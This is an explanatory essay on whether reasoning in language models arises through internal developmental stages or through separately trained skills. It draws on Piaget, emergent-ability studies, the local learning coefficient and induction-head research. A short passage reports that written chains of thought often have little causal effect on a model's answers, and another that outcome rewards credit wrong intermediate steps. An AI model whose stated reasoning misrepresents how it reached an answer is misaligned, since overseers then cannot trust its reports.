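# How reasoning arises in trained language models: internal stages or trained skills

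## Two accounts of how a model comes to reason

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary is to come next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. This procedure has no explicit rules for arithmetic or logic, yet models that work this way now solve problems that take many steps, each depending on earlier ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* recounts that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Even the critics in that essay accept that such results are real.

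Researchers disagree about how training produces the ability to reason. On one account, the model's internal organisation passes through distinct stages, and reasoning appears when a new organisation replaces an older one. On the other, the model learns particular skills one at a time because its data or rewards train them, and "reasoning" is a name for having enough of these skills.

### Reasoning as something observable

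*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models work internally, defines multi-step reasoning as drawing a conclusion through a sequence of intermediate steps, each building on the one before. This definition is useful because it doesn't refer to thought or understanding, and an experimenter can check whether a model reliably answers questions that need several dependent steps.

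In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google gave a model this problem: a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more; how many does it have? The addition needs the result of the subtraction: 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9. When the prompt included a different problem with only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the sample answer included its steps, the model wrote out both steps of the apple problem and answered 9. Researchers call such a written series of intermediate steps a chain of thought.

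A model can also take dependent steps without writing them, inside one pass through the network. A pass runs through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use what earlier layers computed, so the depth of the network limits how many steps can follow one another. Writing helps with this limit: once "3" stands in the text, the next pass starts from it. On GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tried. On problems with a single step it gave little or nothing. When the models had to output a row of dots in place of the steps, or to write the steps after the answer, they did about as well as with no steps at all. (Dots did help in some later experiments that Pan and colleagues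 describe, so that result is not general.)

A coherent chain of thought is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. Quanta Magazine reports two findings that support this. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model's performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. Researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that 30 to 60 percent of the steps that open reasoning models wrote had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Finding out how a model reaches its answers therefore requires studying its training and the network itself.

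### What each kind of training rewards

Pretraining is the first and longest part of training. The model processes a large body of text, and at each position an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation, to make the token that follows more probable. The algorithm lowers the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the true next token. Suppose a web page prints the apple problem and ends with "the answer is 9". If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.1, the loss at that point is 2.3 (using natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.5, it is 0.7. The loss for the word "cafeteria", earlier on the page, is calculated the same way and carries the same weight. Pretraining therefore strengthens whatever helps the model predict the page, which might be subtraction, a memory of this very page, or the fact that problems of this type tend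 to have small answers.

The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably stop after answering a question. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives the right name, then continues with loosely related fragments of web text. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers in two sentences and stops.

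Post-training covers all later training, and two forms of it matter most for reasoning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model examples, such as the apple problem with a worked solution, and training again raises the probability of each token in the example. This makes the model more likely to write "23 − 20 = 3" where the example does. An equally correct solution, such as adding the 6 apples first and then subtracting 20, counts as an error wherever its tokens differ from the example's.

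Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model without the worked solution. The model writes several attempts, a program compares each final answer with 9, and training makes the attempts that pass more probable. Formally, training raises the expected value of a reward r, where r = 1 for an attempt that ends in 9 and r = 0 for any other. The intermediate steps do not affect r, so an attempt that contains 23 − 20 = 4 followed by 4 + 6 = 9 gets the same reward as a correct one. Developers usually also tune their models on human preferences between whole answers, which Lambert describes as largely a matter of style.

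The developer chooses this division of labour. A developmental stage here means a period of training during which the model has a distinct internal organisation, and it need not begin or end when the developer changes methods.

### Checkpoints and circuits

To find out when an ability arrives, researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at successive points in training. They can give each copy the apple problem and note when the answer changes from 27 to 9. Outsiders can do this only if the developer publishes the checkpoints. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits public collections such as Pythia with making it possible to study training systematically. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a current open model released with checkpoints from every major phase of training, including reinforcement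 learning. The companies with the strongest models keep the workings of those models secret, so most of the evidence about development comes from smaller, open models, and it is uncertain how far that evidence applies to the strongest ones.

Checkpoints show when a model's performance changes, and a circuit is one way to describe what changed inside it. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running sum that later components read. A circuit is a set of these components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known circuit, two attention heads work together to continue a repeated sequence.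 If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" has just occurred again, they raise the probability of "B".

As an illustration, a circuit for the apple problem might include heads that bring 23 and 20 to the position where the model must write a result, and perceptrons that turn this pair into 3. Researchers test such a claim by switching components off, or overwriting their output with their output from another question, and checking whether the answer changes as the proposed circuit implies. Barez and colleagues warn that such a test can confirm one pathway and miss others that contribute to the same answer.

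### The two claims, and how each could fail

The stage account comes from research on how circuits form during training and which other circuits they compete with and replace. Kendiukhov (2025) surveys this research in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*. Pan and colleagues report a strong version of the account for reasoning within a single forward pass, in which the ability often appears suddenly when a circuit that generalises replaces one that memorised.

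The account predicts an interval of training in which the model's internal organisation changes, along with its performance on many tasks that depend on the new organisation. Between two checkpoints, the model should begin to solve the apple problem, a question about the date ten days after a postponed concert, and a logic puzzle with no numbers in it, even if the training text contains very different amounts of each. Disabling the new structure should impair performance on all of them. If performance on the tasks improves at scattered times, or if nobody can find a boundary in the internal measurements, the claim fails for that model. Pan and colleagues caution that most of the existing support for their version comes from toy models trained from scratch on synthetic tasks, and they consider it an open question whether the same transitions govern the development of large models.

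The apple problem requires adding and subtracting small numbers, keeping track of a quantity through a short story, and treating "bought 6 more" as an increase. On the skill account, each of these operations has its own learning curve, and when a model learns it depends on how often, and in what form, it appears in the training data. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of this account in which a model should not learn a composite task before the tasks that compose it. Data clearly has a strong effect on timing at least for vocabulary, since Barez and colleagues note that a word's frequency in the training text is the main predictor of when a model acquires it.

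The skill account also predicts that extra subtraction exercises will improve subtraction and the tasks that use it, but change performance on the logic puzzle very little. It would count against the account if performance on the puzzle improved just as much, or if abilities with very different amounts of training data repeatedly appeared at the same time.

Kambhampati's own hypothesis, which he described to Quanta Magazine, is close to the skill account but credits models with less ability. He thinks reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is nearer to matching. He argues that models improve fastest at mathematics and programming because answers in those fields can be checked, so a model can learn from enough examples what solution steps look like without learning the general procedure. As support, he cites a 2025 Apple study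 in which the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on harder problems. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI calls that study wrong, attributes its results to a training quirk of models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He also says it would be interesting to revisit the results, so his reply is best treated as a testable claim about newer models.

A third possibility is elicitation, in which training makes a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, without giving it a new internal organisation or new skills. The apple problem is a small example, since the same weights produced both 27 and 9 and only the prompt differed.

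### How both accounts can hold

The two accounts compete only when they describe the same thing at the same level. Barez and colleagues discuss small networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Such a network fits its training examples early but fails on new ones for a long time. Its score on new examples then rises sharply, even though the circuit responsible has been growing gradually all along. In theory, a model's average loss can also fall smoothly while the model gains many separate skills, each abruptly but at a different time. So whether a change was sudden depends on what researchers measure.

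The accounts may also apply to different parts of training. Pretraining could involve reorganisations that affect many tasks, and post-training could then build on the result by adding skills one by one. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) follows OLMo 3 7B, an open model, through supervised fine-tuning on reasoning. A region in layers 8 to 14 gradually took shape and separated from the rest of the model, and copying it into the base model brought gains while the pattern was still forming. This internal reorganisation bears on reasoning but has no sharp boundary, so it fits neither account neatly.

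The order in which abilities appear cannot by itself show which account is right. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) tracks a small model that mainly learned the regularities of language first and developed its arithmetic later. This order is consistent with two stages, but it would also be expected under the skill account, because networks generally learn the simple statistics of their data before the complex ones, as Barez and colleagues explain. Telling the accounts apart requires knowing which abilities changed together and whether anything inside the model reorganised when they did.

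### What depends on the answer

Suppose a developer has tested a partly trained model on word problems and wants to know about a hazardous ability that nobody has tested. If skills arrive separately, the developer should look at what the training data exercises and test the component skills, because success on word problems is poor evidence of whether the model has the hazardous ability. If reasoning arrives when the model reorganises internally, a model that has just reorganised may have abilities that nobody looked for, even if a checkpoint from shortly before shows no sign of them. For this reason, Barez and colleagues hold that tests on intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model. Measuring a circuit as it forms might give earlier warning, but in nearly all demonstrations so far, researchers studied the finished mechanism first and then went back through saved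 checkpoints to find its beginnings.

The meaning of a test score also depends on the answer. The apple problem and its solution were published in 2022, and a current model may well have been trained on them, so a correct 9 could be recall. Changing the numbers guards against recall but not against shortcuts. Pan and colleagues describe models that did implicit arithmetic by treating operations as if their order never mattered. These models could handle problems in a fixed format, but their performance collapsed when the experimenters shuffled the premises. Failure is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues point out that when a model's GSM8K score stops rising, the score does not show whether the model lacks numerical fluency, multi-step planning or comprehension of the question.

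Even a score without such flaws supports different conclusions under the two accounts. If a shared internal change explains a model's success on fifty types of problem, there is some reason to expect it to succeed on other types that draw on the same change. If the model learned each type separately, the score is evidence only about those fifty, and researchers would need to test the model on any other type.

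## What would count as a developmental stage

Psychologists argued about developmental stages in children long before language models existed. Most of the argument concerned the theory of Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who studied how thinking changes with age. He used "stage" to mean a period in which a child reasons similarly about many problems that look different. In his theory, the stages follow a fixed order, and each involves a fundamentally different way of thinking.

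Piaget proposed four stages, which Kazmerski describes in *Does Cognitive Development Progress Through Distinct Stages?* (2020). In the sensorimotor stage, from birth to age 2, infants think mainly by perceiving and handling things, and before about nine months they don't search for a toy hidden under a cover. In the preoperational stage, up to 6 or 7, children use words and drawings but attend to one dimension at a time, so they say the amount of water increases when it is poured into a taller, thinner glass. In the concrete operational stage, up to 11 or 12, they reason logically in most situations but still run biased experiments when asked what affects the swing of a pendulum. They overcome this bias in the formal operational stage. Some evaluations of language models now borrow these stages, so it matters how well the stages held up for children.

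### Four criteria, and how children did on them

The debate produced four main criteria for a stage. The change must be qualitative, meaning a new kind of thinking rather than more of the old kind. The stages must come in a fixed order. The transition between them must be abrupt, and it must affect many tasks at once. According to *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992), John Flavell stressed the first criterion in 1971, pointing out that moving between stages entails a major reorganisation of thought.

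Children's development did not fit several of these criteria well. In *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, Fischer and Bullock (1984) concluded that behaviour changes gradually, that children develop at different rates in different domains, and that the way they develop varies from child to child. The evidence on breadth fit Piaget's theory especially poorly. In *A Review of Some Piagetian Concepts*, Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) looked at studies that gave the same children several concrete operational tasks, such as sorting objects into classes or putting them in order. Most of these studies found only weak correlations between the abilities.

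This doesn't quite refute Piaget, who never claimed that all the abilities of a stage arrive together. He reported, for example, that children understand that reshaping clay doesn't change its amount before they understand that it doesn't change its weight. But a child's "stage" is not much use for prediction if passing one task is only weak evidence of passing the others. Results also depended on the size of the task. Many children who scored at the lowest stage of ordering with ten sticks could put four sticks in order. Gelman and Baillargeon found little evidence for Piaget's major stages, though they left open the possibility of stages within a single domain, such as number.

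A weaker version of the stage idea survived in the skill theory that Fischer (1980) set out in *A theory of cognitive development*. In this theory, a person's particular skills develop step by step from physical actions into representations and then abstractions. Each skill changes continuously. A stagelike shift appears only across the person's whole profile of skills, and within highly practised tasks, as the person reaches their best level of performance. Fischer and Bullock call the large shifts "levels" and think there are about four of them between the ages of 4 and 18, each a time of rapid change across many domains, though not all. Learning a concept such as addition is also a qualitative change, but they don't count it as a level by itself. They admit that researchers had not specified how big a change has to be to count.

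### Why a fixed order proves little

Piaget treated a constant order of succession as the minimum requirement for a stage. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, showed why meeting this requirement is weak evidence for a stage. If ability B consists of ability A plus something else, a child can have neither, A alone, or both, but never B alone. For example, children everywhere learn to add before they learn to multiply because multiplication is repeated addition. We don't need a stage of mental development to explain that order. Brainerd called this a measurement sequence, because the order is built into what the tests measure. He argued that many of Piaget's sequences were measurement sequences.

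The apple problem from the previous section is built the same way, since it contains a subtraction. If every model learns to subtract before it can solve such problems, the order comes from how the problems are built. If a model solved them without being able to subtract, we would suspect a faulty test or a memorised answer. An order would be more interesting if the later task did not contain the earlier one and the order stayed the same despite large changes in the training data.

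Whether an order is fixed also depends on how one describes the steps. Fischer and Bullock imagine a boy who first learns to play the role of father and a girl who first learns the role of mother. Both then learn the other role, and finally how the two roles interact. The children follow different sequences if the steps are described by role, but the same sequence if they are described as "one role, two roles, two related roles". "Single steps before several steps" is similarly broad and would fit almost any model that learns to reason at all.

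Some theorists deliberately derive stages from tasks. *Presenting the Formal Theory of Hierarchical Complexity* (2008) assigns every task a natural number as its order of complexity. Theo Dawson explains in a paper for the Jean Piaget Society that a higher-order action organises actions from the order below to achieve something they could not achieve alone. This may be a good way to compare task difficulty across subjects. By Brainerd's argument, though, the order does not show that the learner reorganised.

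Teaching can also produce what looks like a stage. In *What Developmental Milestones Are You Missing?*, a 2015 essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander argues that if cultures reach developmental milestones at different rates, or never reach some of them, then the milestones are difficult mental operations, and whether people learn them depends on how hard their surroundings push them to. He labels the essay speculative, and it relies partly on a dated comparison between children and "primitive" cultures.

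There is better evidence for the general idea. Kazmerski reports that children of pottery makers in Mexican villages learn unusually early that reshaping clay doesn't change its amount, and that formal operational reasoning tends not to appear without scientific education. But Gelman and Baillargeon describe a study of causal reasoning in Mali in which results were similar for children who were in school and those who weren't.

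Piaget allowed that children in New Guinea might understand parts of geometry much earlier or later than children in Geneva, as long as the order stayed the same. So the early success of the potters' children could reflect either a general stage or a taught skill. If they reached a general stage early, they should also be early with water and rows of coins, whereas a taught skill should help them mainly with clay. Researchers can run this kind of experiment directly on language models by training copies of one model on different mixtures of text.

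### How a score can create a jump

On Piaget's hidden-toy task, infants go from not reaching for the toy to reaching for it fairly quickly, near the end of their first year. The psychologist Adele Diamond varied how long they had to wait before reaching. Kazmerski reports that infants succeeded at 6 months if the wait was no longer than two seconds, and at 7 months if no longer than four. A test with one fixed, longer wait would make this gradual improvement look sudden.

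The same thing happens when researchers score a long answer as either right or wrong. If a problem takes ten independent steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
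| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

Between the first two rows, the model gets three more steps out of ten right, and its score rises by only 11 percentage points. Between the second and third, it gets one and a half more steps right, and its score rises by 49 points. To a developer who tests only a few checkpoints, the ability seems to appear suddenly. The model in the first row would probably score zero on a test with 100 problems, although it gets half the steps right.

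Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). At the time, researchers were reporting abilities that seemed absent from small models and appeared suddenly in larger ones. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the correct tokens, the sudden gains became smooth. They compared models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one model, but the scoring problem is the same.

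Later work showed that the metric doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test performance against pretraining loss and found that, on some benchmarks, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold. On multiple-choice tests, the threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the correct choice. So the 2023 paper is a good reason to distrust a jump in an all-or-nothing score, but it doesn't show that models never change suddenly.

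Researchers can also use the ten-step formula as a check. They can measure how often each step succeeds, calculate how often the whole answer should be right, and compare this with the actual score. If the predicted and actual curves match, the formula is enough to explain the curve's shape, but not why the steps improved. If whole answers improve much faster than the formula predicts, the steps may not be independent. For example, the model might have started to catch its own mistakes, or stopped misreading questions in a way that spoiled several steps at once.

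### Turning the criteria into tests for a model

A score alone can describe a stage but not explain it. Brainerd gives the example of a mother who asks why her one-year-old sucks his thumb. The answer "because he is in the oral stage" just repeats that he sucks his thumb, unless someone can measure the cause of the stage separately from the behaviour. Brainerd thought Piaget's theory failed here because Piaget inferred mental structures from the tasks children solved, then used those structures to explain why they solved them. Even Fischer came to a similar view. In *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?*, he, Dawson-Tunik and Stein wrote that stages describe phenomena and that a theory needs principles that explain them.

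Brainerd's example of stages that explain something comes from salamander embryos. The biologist George Coghill described five stages in their movement, from a simple muscular contraction to swimming, and matched them to changes in the nervous system that he could measure separately. Language models are closer in this respect to these embryos than to Piaget's children, because researchers can examine the weights and activity of an open model at every checkpoint.

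The first essential test for a developmental stage is whether researchers can identify an internal change without looking at the scores it is supposed to explain. A well-known candidate is the circuit of two attention heads that continues repeated sequences. Researchers also need to disable the new structure to check whether it causes the improvement, since the two may merely appear at the same time.

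The other essential test is whether the change improves performance across many kinds of task, because the claim is about reasoning in general rather than one operation. Researchers should choose the tasks in advance, include some with very different content, and check that the same internal change accounts for the gains. Scores can rise together without any change in how a model reasons. For example, a model that learns to give its answer as a single letter may score higher on dozens of multiple-choice tests.

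Flavell suggested that children may be more uniform in their first reaction to a problem than in how they handle it afterwards, and more uniform in everyday thinking than in formal tests. A model could likewise begin many problems in the same new way and still fail some because it lacks a particular skill. Researchers who looked only at final answers would then underestimate how broad the change was.

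Abruptness is useful evidence but not essential. van der Maas and Molenaar propose several signs of a real transition, using catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how smoothly changing causes can produce sudden effects. In their basic model, X and Y are the causes, and behaviour Z settles where

Z³ − YZ − X = 0.

When Y is negative, each X has one value of Z, and behaviour changes smoothly. When Y is 3, any X between −2 and 2 has three solutions, and the middle one is unstable. If X rises slowly from −3, Z stays on the lower branch until X reaches 2, where Z jumps from −1 to 2. If X then falls, Z stays on the upper branch until X reaches −2, a lag called hysteresis. Other signs of a sudden transition are scores that fall into two separate groups and unusually variable responses around the transition.

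The ten-step example has no such lag, because each value of p gives exactly one chance of a correct answer. To look for a real transition, researchers could train many copies of a model from different random starting weights and see whether their scores at the same checkpoint form two groups. After an ability appears, they could also gradually reduce the share of some kind of training data and see whether the ability outlasts the conditions that produced it. These tests would be expensive, and ordinary forgetting could make the second harder to interpret.

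van der Maas and Molenaar require the causes to change continuously. A child whose behaviour changes suddenly on entering a new school may be reacting to the school, although they note that other psychologists accept such causes. Developers create similar breaks when they switch a model from web text to mathematics, or from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A reorganisation may well follow, but the timing of the jump is then poor evidence that the model was developing towards it anyway.

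A fixed order is the weakest of the four criteria. It can support a claim about stages only alongside other evidence, and only after researchers have ruled out prerequisites and the order of the training data as explanations.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a model's accuracy at three-digit subtraction rises from 5 to 95 percent within a few checkpoints, while its performance on logic puzzles, dates and stories doesn't change. The rise remains when researchers score each digit separately, and they find a new circuit that causes it. This is a real qualitative change, and someone studying only arithmetic might reasonably call it a transition within that domain, but it is not a stage of reasoning. Fischer and Bullock would call it a step, as they would a child's learning to add. If the same circuit later proved necessary for date problems and for tracking quantities in stories, the case for a broader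 change would be stronger, though there is no agreement on how many tasks would be enough.

A model might reorganise gradually over a third of its training, with components that handled separate kinds of problem coming to share one mechanism for tracking intermediate results. No benchmark score would jump, but performance would improve on nearly every task that needs several steps, and disabling the mechanism would undo most of the improvement. The traditional definition would exclude this change because it isn't abrupt, although even boiling takes time, as van der Maas and Molenaar point out. The change should still count as a transition between stages if the organisation was fairly stable before it and became stable again afterwards.

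Without those stable periods, if the mechanism changes at a steady rate from the first checkpoint to the last, any division into stages is arbitrary. A researcher could count three stages or seven, with no evidence from the model to favour either number. The region that formed gradually in OLMo 3 7B during fine-tuning is hard to classify for this reason. A slow change can still be a stage, but researchers would have to show that this one had a beginning and an end.

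## Stages detected inside models during pretraining

The best-studied internal change in pretraining is the formation of induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), and much later research on stages in pretraining builds on their result.

### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

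Suppose a model is processing a novel about the Dursleys, and its vocabulary splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley". The second time "D" appears, "urs" is a good guess for the next token, even if the name is too rare for the model to have memorised. This prediction requires two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it, so the first "urs" is marked as following "D". In the later layer, an induction head at the second "D" uses this record to attend to the first "urs", and raises the probability that "urs" comes next. Without the record, the induction head could attend to the first "D" but couldn't identify the token after it.

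This is one form of in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text better. Researchers often measure it by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. If the average loss is 4.0 on the 50th token and 3.6 on the 500th, the score is −0.4. A more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues found that this score dropped over a short stretch of training, during which induction heads appeared and the loss curve had a visible bump.

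That is close to what the stage account predicts, since a new internal structure appears together with a change in behaviour on any text with repeated passages. But Olsson and colleagues knew which circuit to look for, and a general method for finding stages also has to detect changes nobody expected.

### How the local learning coefficient works

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for such changes using the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. For example, if the predictions depend on two weights only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the predictions.

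The LLC measures how much of this slack a solution has. Take a model's trained weights and consider all the nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Call the volume of this set V(ε). As ε gets smaller the volume shrinks, and, leaving aside a slowly changing logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ,

where c is a constant and the exponent λ is the LLC.

An example with three weights shows where the exponent comes from. If the loss rises as w², keeping the increase below ε means keeping w within about ε^(1/2) of its trained value. If it rises as w⁴, the permitted range is about ε^(1/4), which is much wider when ε is small. A weight that doesn't affect the loss can take any value. The volume scales as the product of the three ranges, so its exponent is the sum of theirs.

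| Increase in loss near the trained weights | LLC | Volume left when ε falls to a hundredth |
|---|---:|---:|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3/2 | 1/1000 |
| w₁² + w₂² (w₃ has no effect) | 1 | 1/100 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 1 | 1/100 |

Multiplying any of these terms by a constant leaves the LLC unchanged, so it does not measure how steep the loss is. It is closer to a count of the directions in which the data constrain the weights, where loosely constrained directions count only partly. Researchers therefore also treat it as a measure of complexity.

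The theory gives a reason to expect stages. In Bayesian inference with n training examples, each region of possible weights has a cost of roughly

nL + λ ln n,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region, and the region with the lowest cost gets most of the probability. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but an LLC 10 higher. The simple solution wins until 0.01n exceeds 10 ln n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. After that the preference switches quickly to the complex one.

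Language models are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian inference. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the general connection between the two is not yet understood, and the earlier evidence they cite comes from small autoencoders. The theory is a reason to look for stages in the LLC, but it doesn't guarantee they will appear.

Nobody can calculate the LLC of a language model exactly, so Hoogland and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint's weights, they take many small steps that combine gradient descent with random noise and a pull back towards the starting weights. They average how much the loss during these steps exceeds the checkpoint's loss, then multiply by a constant. If more of the nearby weight settings have low loss, the steps raise the loss less and the estimate is lower. The LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a half-trained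 model is usually not at one. The estimates were stable anyway, and Hoogland and colleagues call the reason for this an open theoretical problem.

They estimated the LLC for checkpoints throughout training and drew a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve went flat. Once they had fixed the settings, a program could find the boundaries without further judgement. But the boundaries it finds depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether time is on a logarithmic scale, and how flat a stretch has to be to count.

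### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no multilayer perceptrons. They trained it for 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. They identified five stages from the LLC curve and used separate measurements to determine what the model was learning in most of them.

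| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

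In stage 1 the model learned which token most often follows another, such as "ll" after "te". By the end of this stage, its loss was within 0.3 of the lowest possible using only this information. In stage 2 it got better at predicting longer fragments, such as the four tokens that make up "Python". Deleting the model's information about token positions made no noticeable difference before stage 2 but raised the loss during it. The two stages that completed the induction circuit account for only 13 percent of the total fall in loss, so someone looking only at the size of the improvement could easily have missed them.

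The circuit formed more gradually than is commonly thought. Stages 3 and 4 together take up about a fifth of training. In stage 2, the heads that later formed the circuit were already beginning to read from and write to the same part of the running sum, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs changed measurably.

When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the run with five random seeds, the first four stages appeared each time, though in three of the runs the last stage split in two. They also trained a much smaller transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, to work out linear relationships from examples in its input. It went through five stages in all five of its runs. In two of those stages, the LLC fell and the model kept improving on typical inputs while getting worse on unusually large ones. A falling LLC means the solution is getting simpler, but there is no full theoretical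 explanation yet for why it falls.

These stages do well on one test for a developmental stage, which is that the internal change must be found without consulting the task scores it should explain, because their boundaries come from the loss around the weights. The order of the stages is weaker evidence. An induction head needs previous-token heads to work, so stage 3 before stage 4 is the kind of sequence that Brainerd warned about. The word "stage" also has a slightly different meaning here. For Piaget a stage was a stable period between transitions, whereas each of these stages is a period of change between brief pauses. The LLC rises both before and after two of the pauses, so they count as boundaries only because the curve is flat enough there.

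Hoogland and colleagues show that the LLC and the model's structure change at about the same times. They don't show that one causes the other, and they leave that question to future work. An earlier version's title had "Drives" where the final title has "and", which fits the evidence better.

### Timing and turnover in larger models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads across checkpoints of three open models that each use about a billion parameters per token. He gave each checkpoint random sequences containing "A B" and later "A" again, and counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the earlier "B" at least 50 times as much as to an average position.

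He also counted attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, whatever that token is. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head has to put them somewhere even when no token is relevant.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total training tokens | 300 billion | 3,048 billion | 5,117 billion |
| First checkpoint with three induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
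| First checkpoint where half of all heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |

Induction heads therefore formed in the first 2 percent of training or earlier, and most sinks formed much later. OLMoE's earliest available checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed earlier than the table shows. The share of heads that were sinks rose from 7 to 70 percent between two neighbouring checkpoints in OLMo but rose gradually in OLMoE, although Xu describes both models as trained on the same corpus. This may be because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the comparison is based on a single training run of each model. The two OLMo checkpoints are also 147 billion tokens apart, so the rise between them may have been quite gradual.

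The set of induction heads changed after the circuit first formed. Of the heads that passed the test either at that point or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost entirely lost the pattern by the end of training.

Xu switched off some of the heads that had lost their earlier function. In Pythia, these heads had become attention sinks. Removing them had lowered accuracy on repeated sequences by 10 percentage points when the circuit formed, but it no longer hurt the model. One of the OLMoE heads had instead begun to detect earlier occurrences of the current token, which is also part of the induction computation, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3 points. These tests are noisy because the final models got only 4 to 5 percent of the synthetic sequences right.

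This turnover complicates defining stages by internal organisation. The set of heads kept changing long after the circuit formed, although the computation they carried out together was stable from early on. Defining organisation as that computation is more useful for predicting behaviour, but researchers who do so can't identify a stage just by checking whether particular heads are still there.

Induction on identical tokens is also only a small part of what larger models do with their input. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies prompts that label sentences with arbitrary words, such as "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and end with an unlabelled sentence. In three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, middle-layer heads add to each label a record of the kind of sentence before it. Reader heads in higher layers compare the new sentence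 with these records and copy the matching label. These heads are in effect induction heads that match a category instead of a token. If no label has appeared twice, they mostly attend to the first token and favour no label.

Across checkpoints, OLMo-2 first developed the ability to copy a repeated label, then the habit of falling back on the first token, and finally the ability to match by category. Gao and Gao point out that each part depends on the ones before it, so the fixed order is again poor evidence of a general stage. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 never developed the readers or learned the task. Size alone can't explain this, because the same kind of circuit appears in a 0.6-billion-parameter model from another family.

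### Phases in the shape of representations

Counting heads still requires a guess about which heads matter. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, looked instead at the vectors a model computes for the last token of many different texts, and asked in how many directions these vectors vary. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the variation along each direction, the effective number of directions is

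exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

If four directions have equal shares of the variation, the result is 4. If one has 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, the result is about 1.2.

In OLMo-2 and Pythia models of various sizes, this number fell, rose, then fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily. The first fall was brief, and checkpoints from this period produced repetitive text. During the rise, the models' probabilities came to resemble the statistics of short word sequences in the training data, and this resemblance peaked near the end of the rise. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, improved mainly during the second fall.

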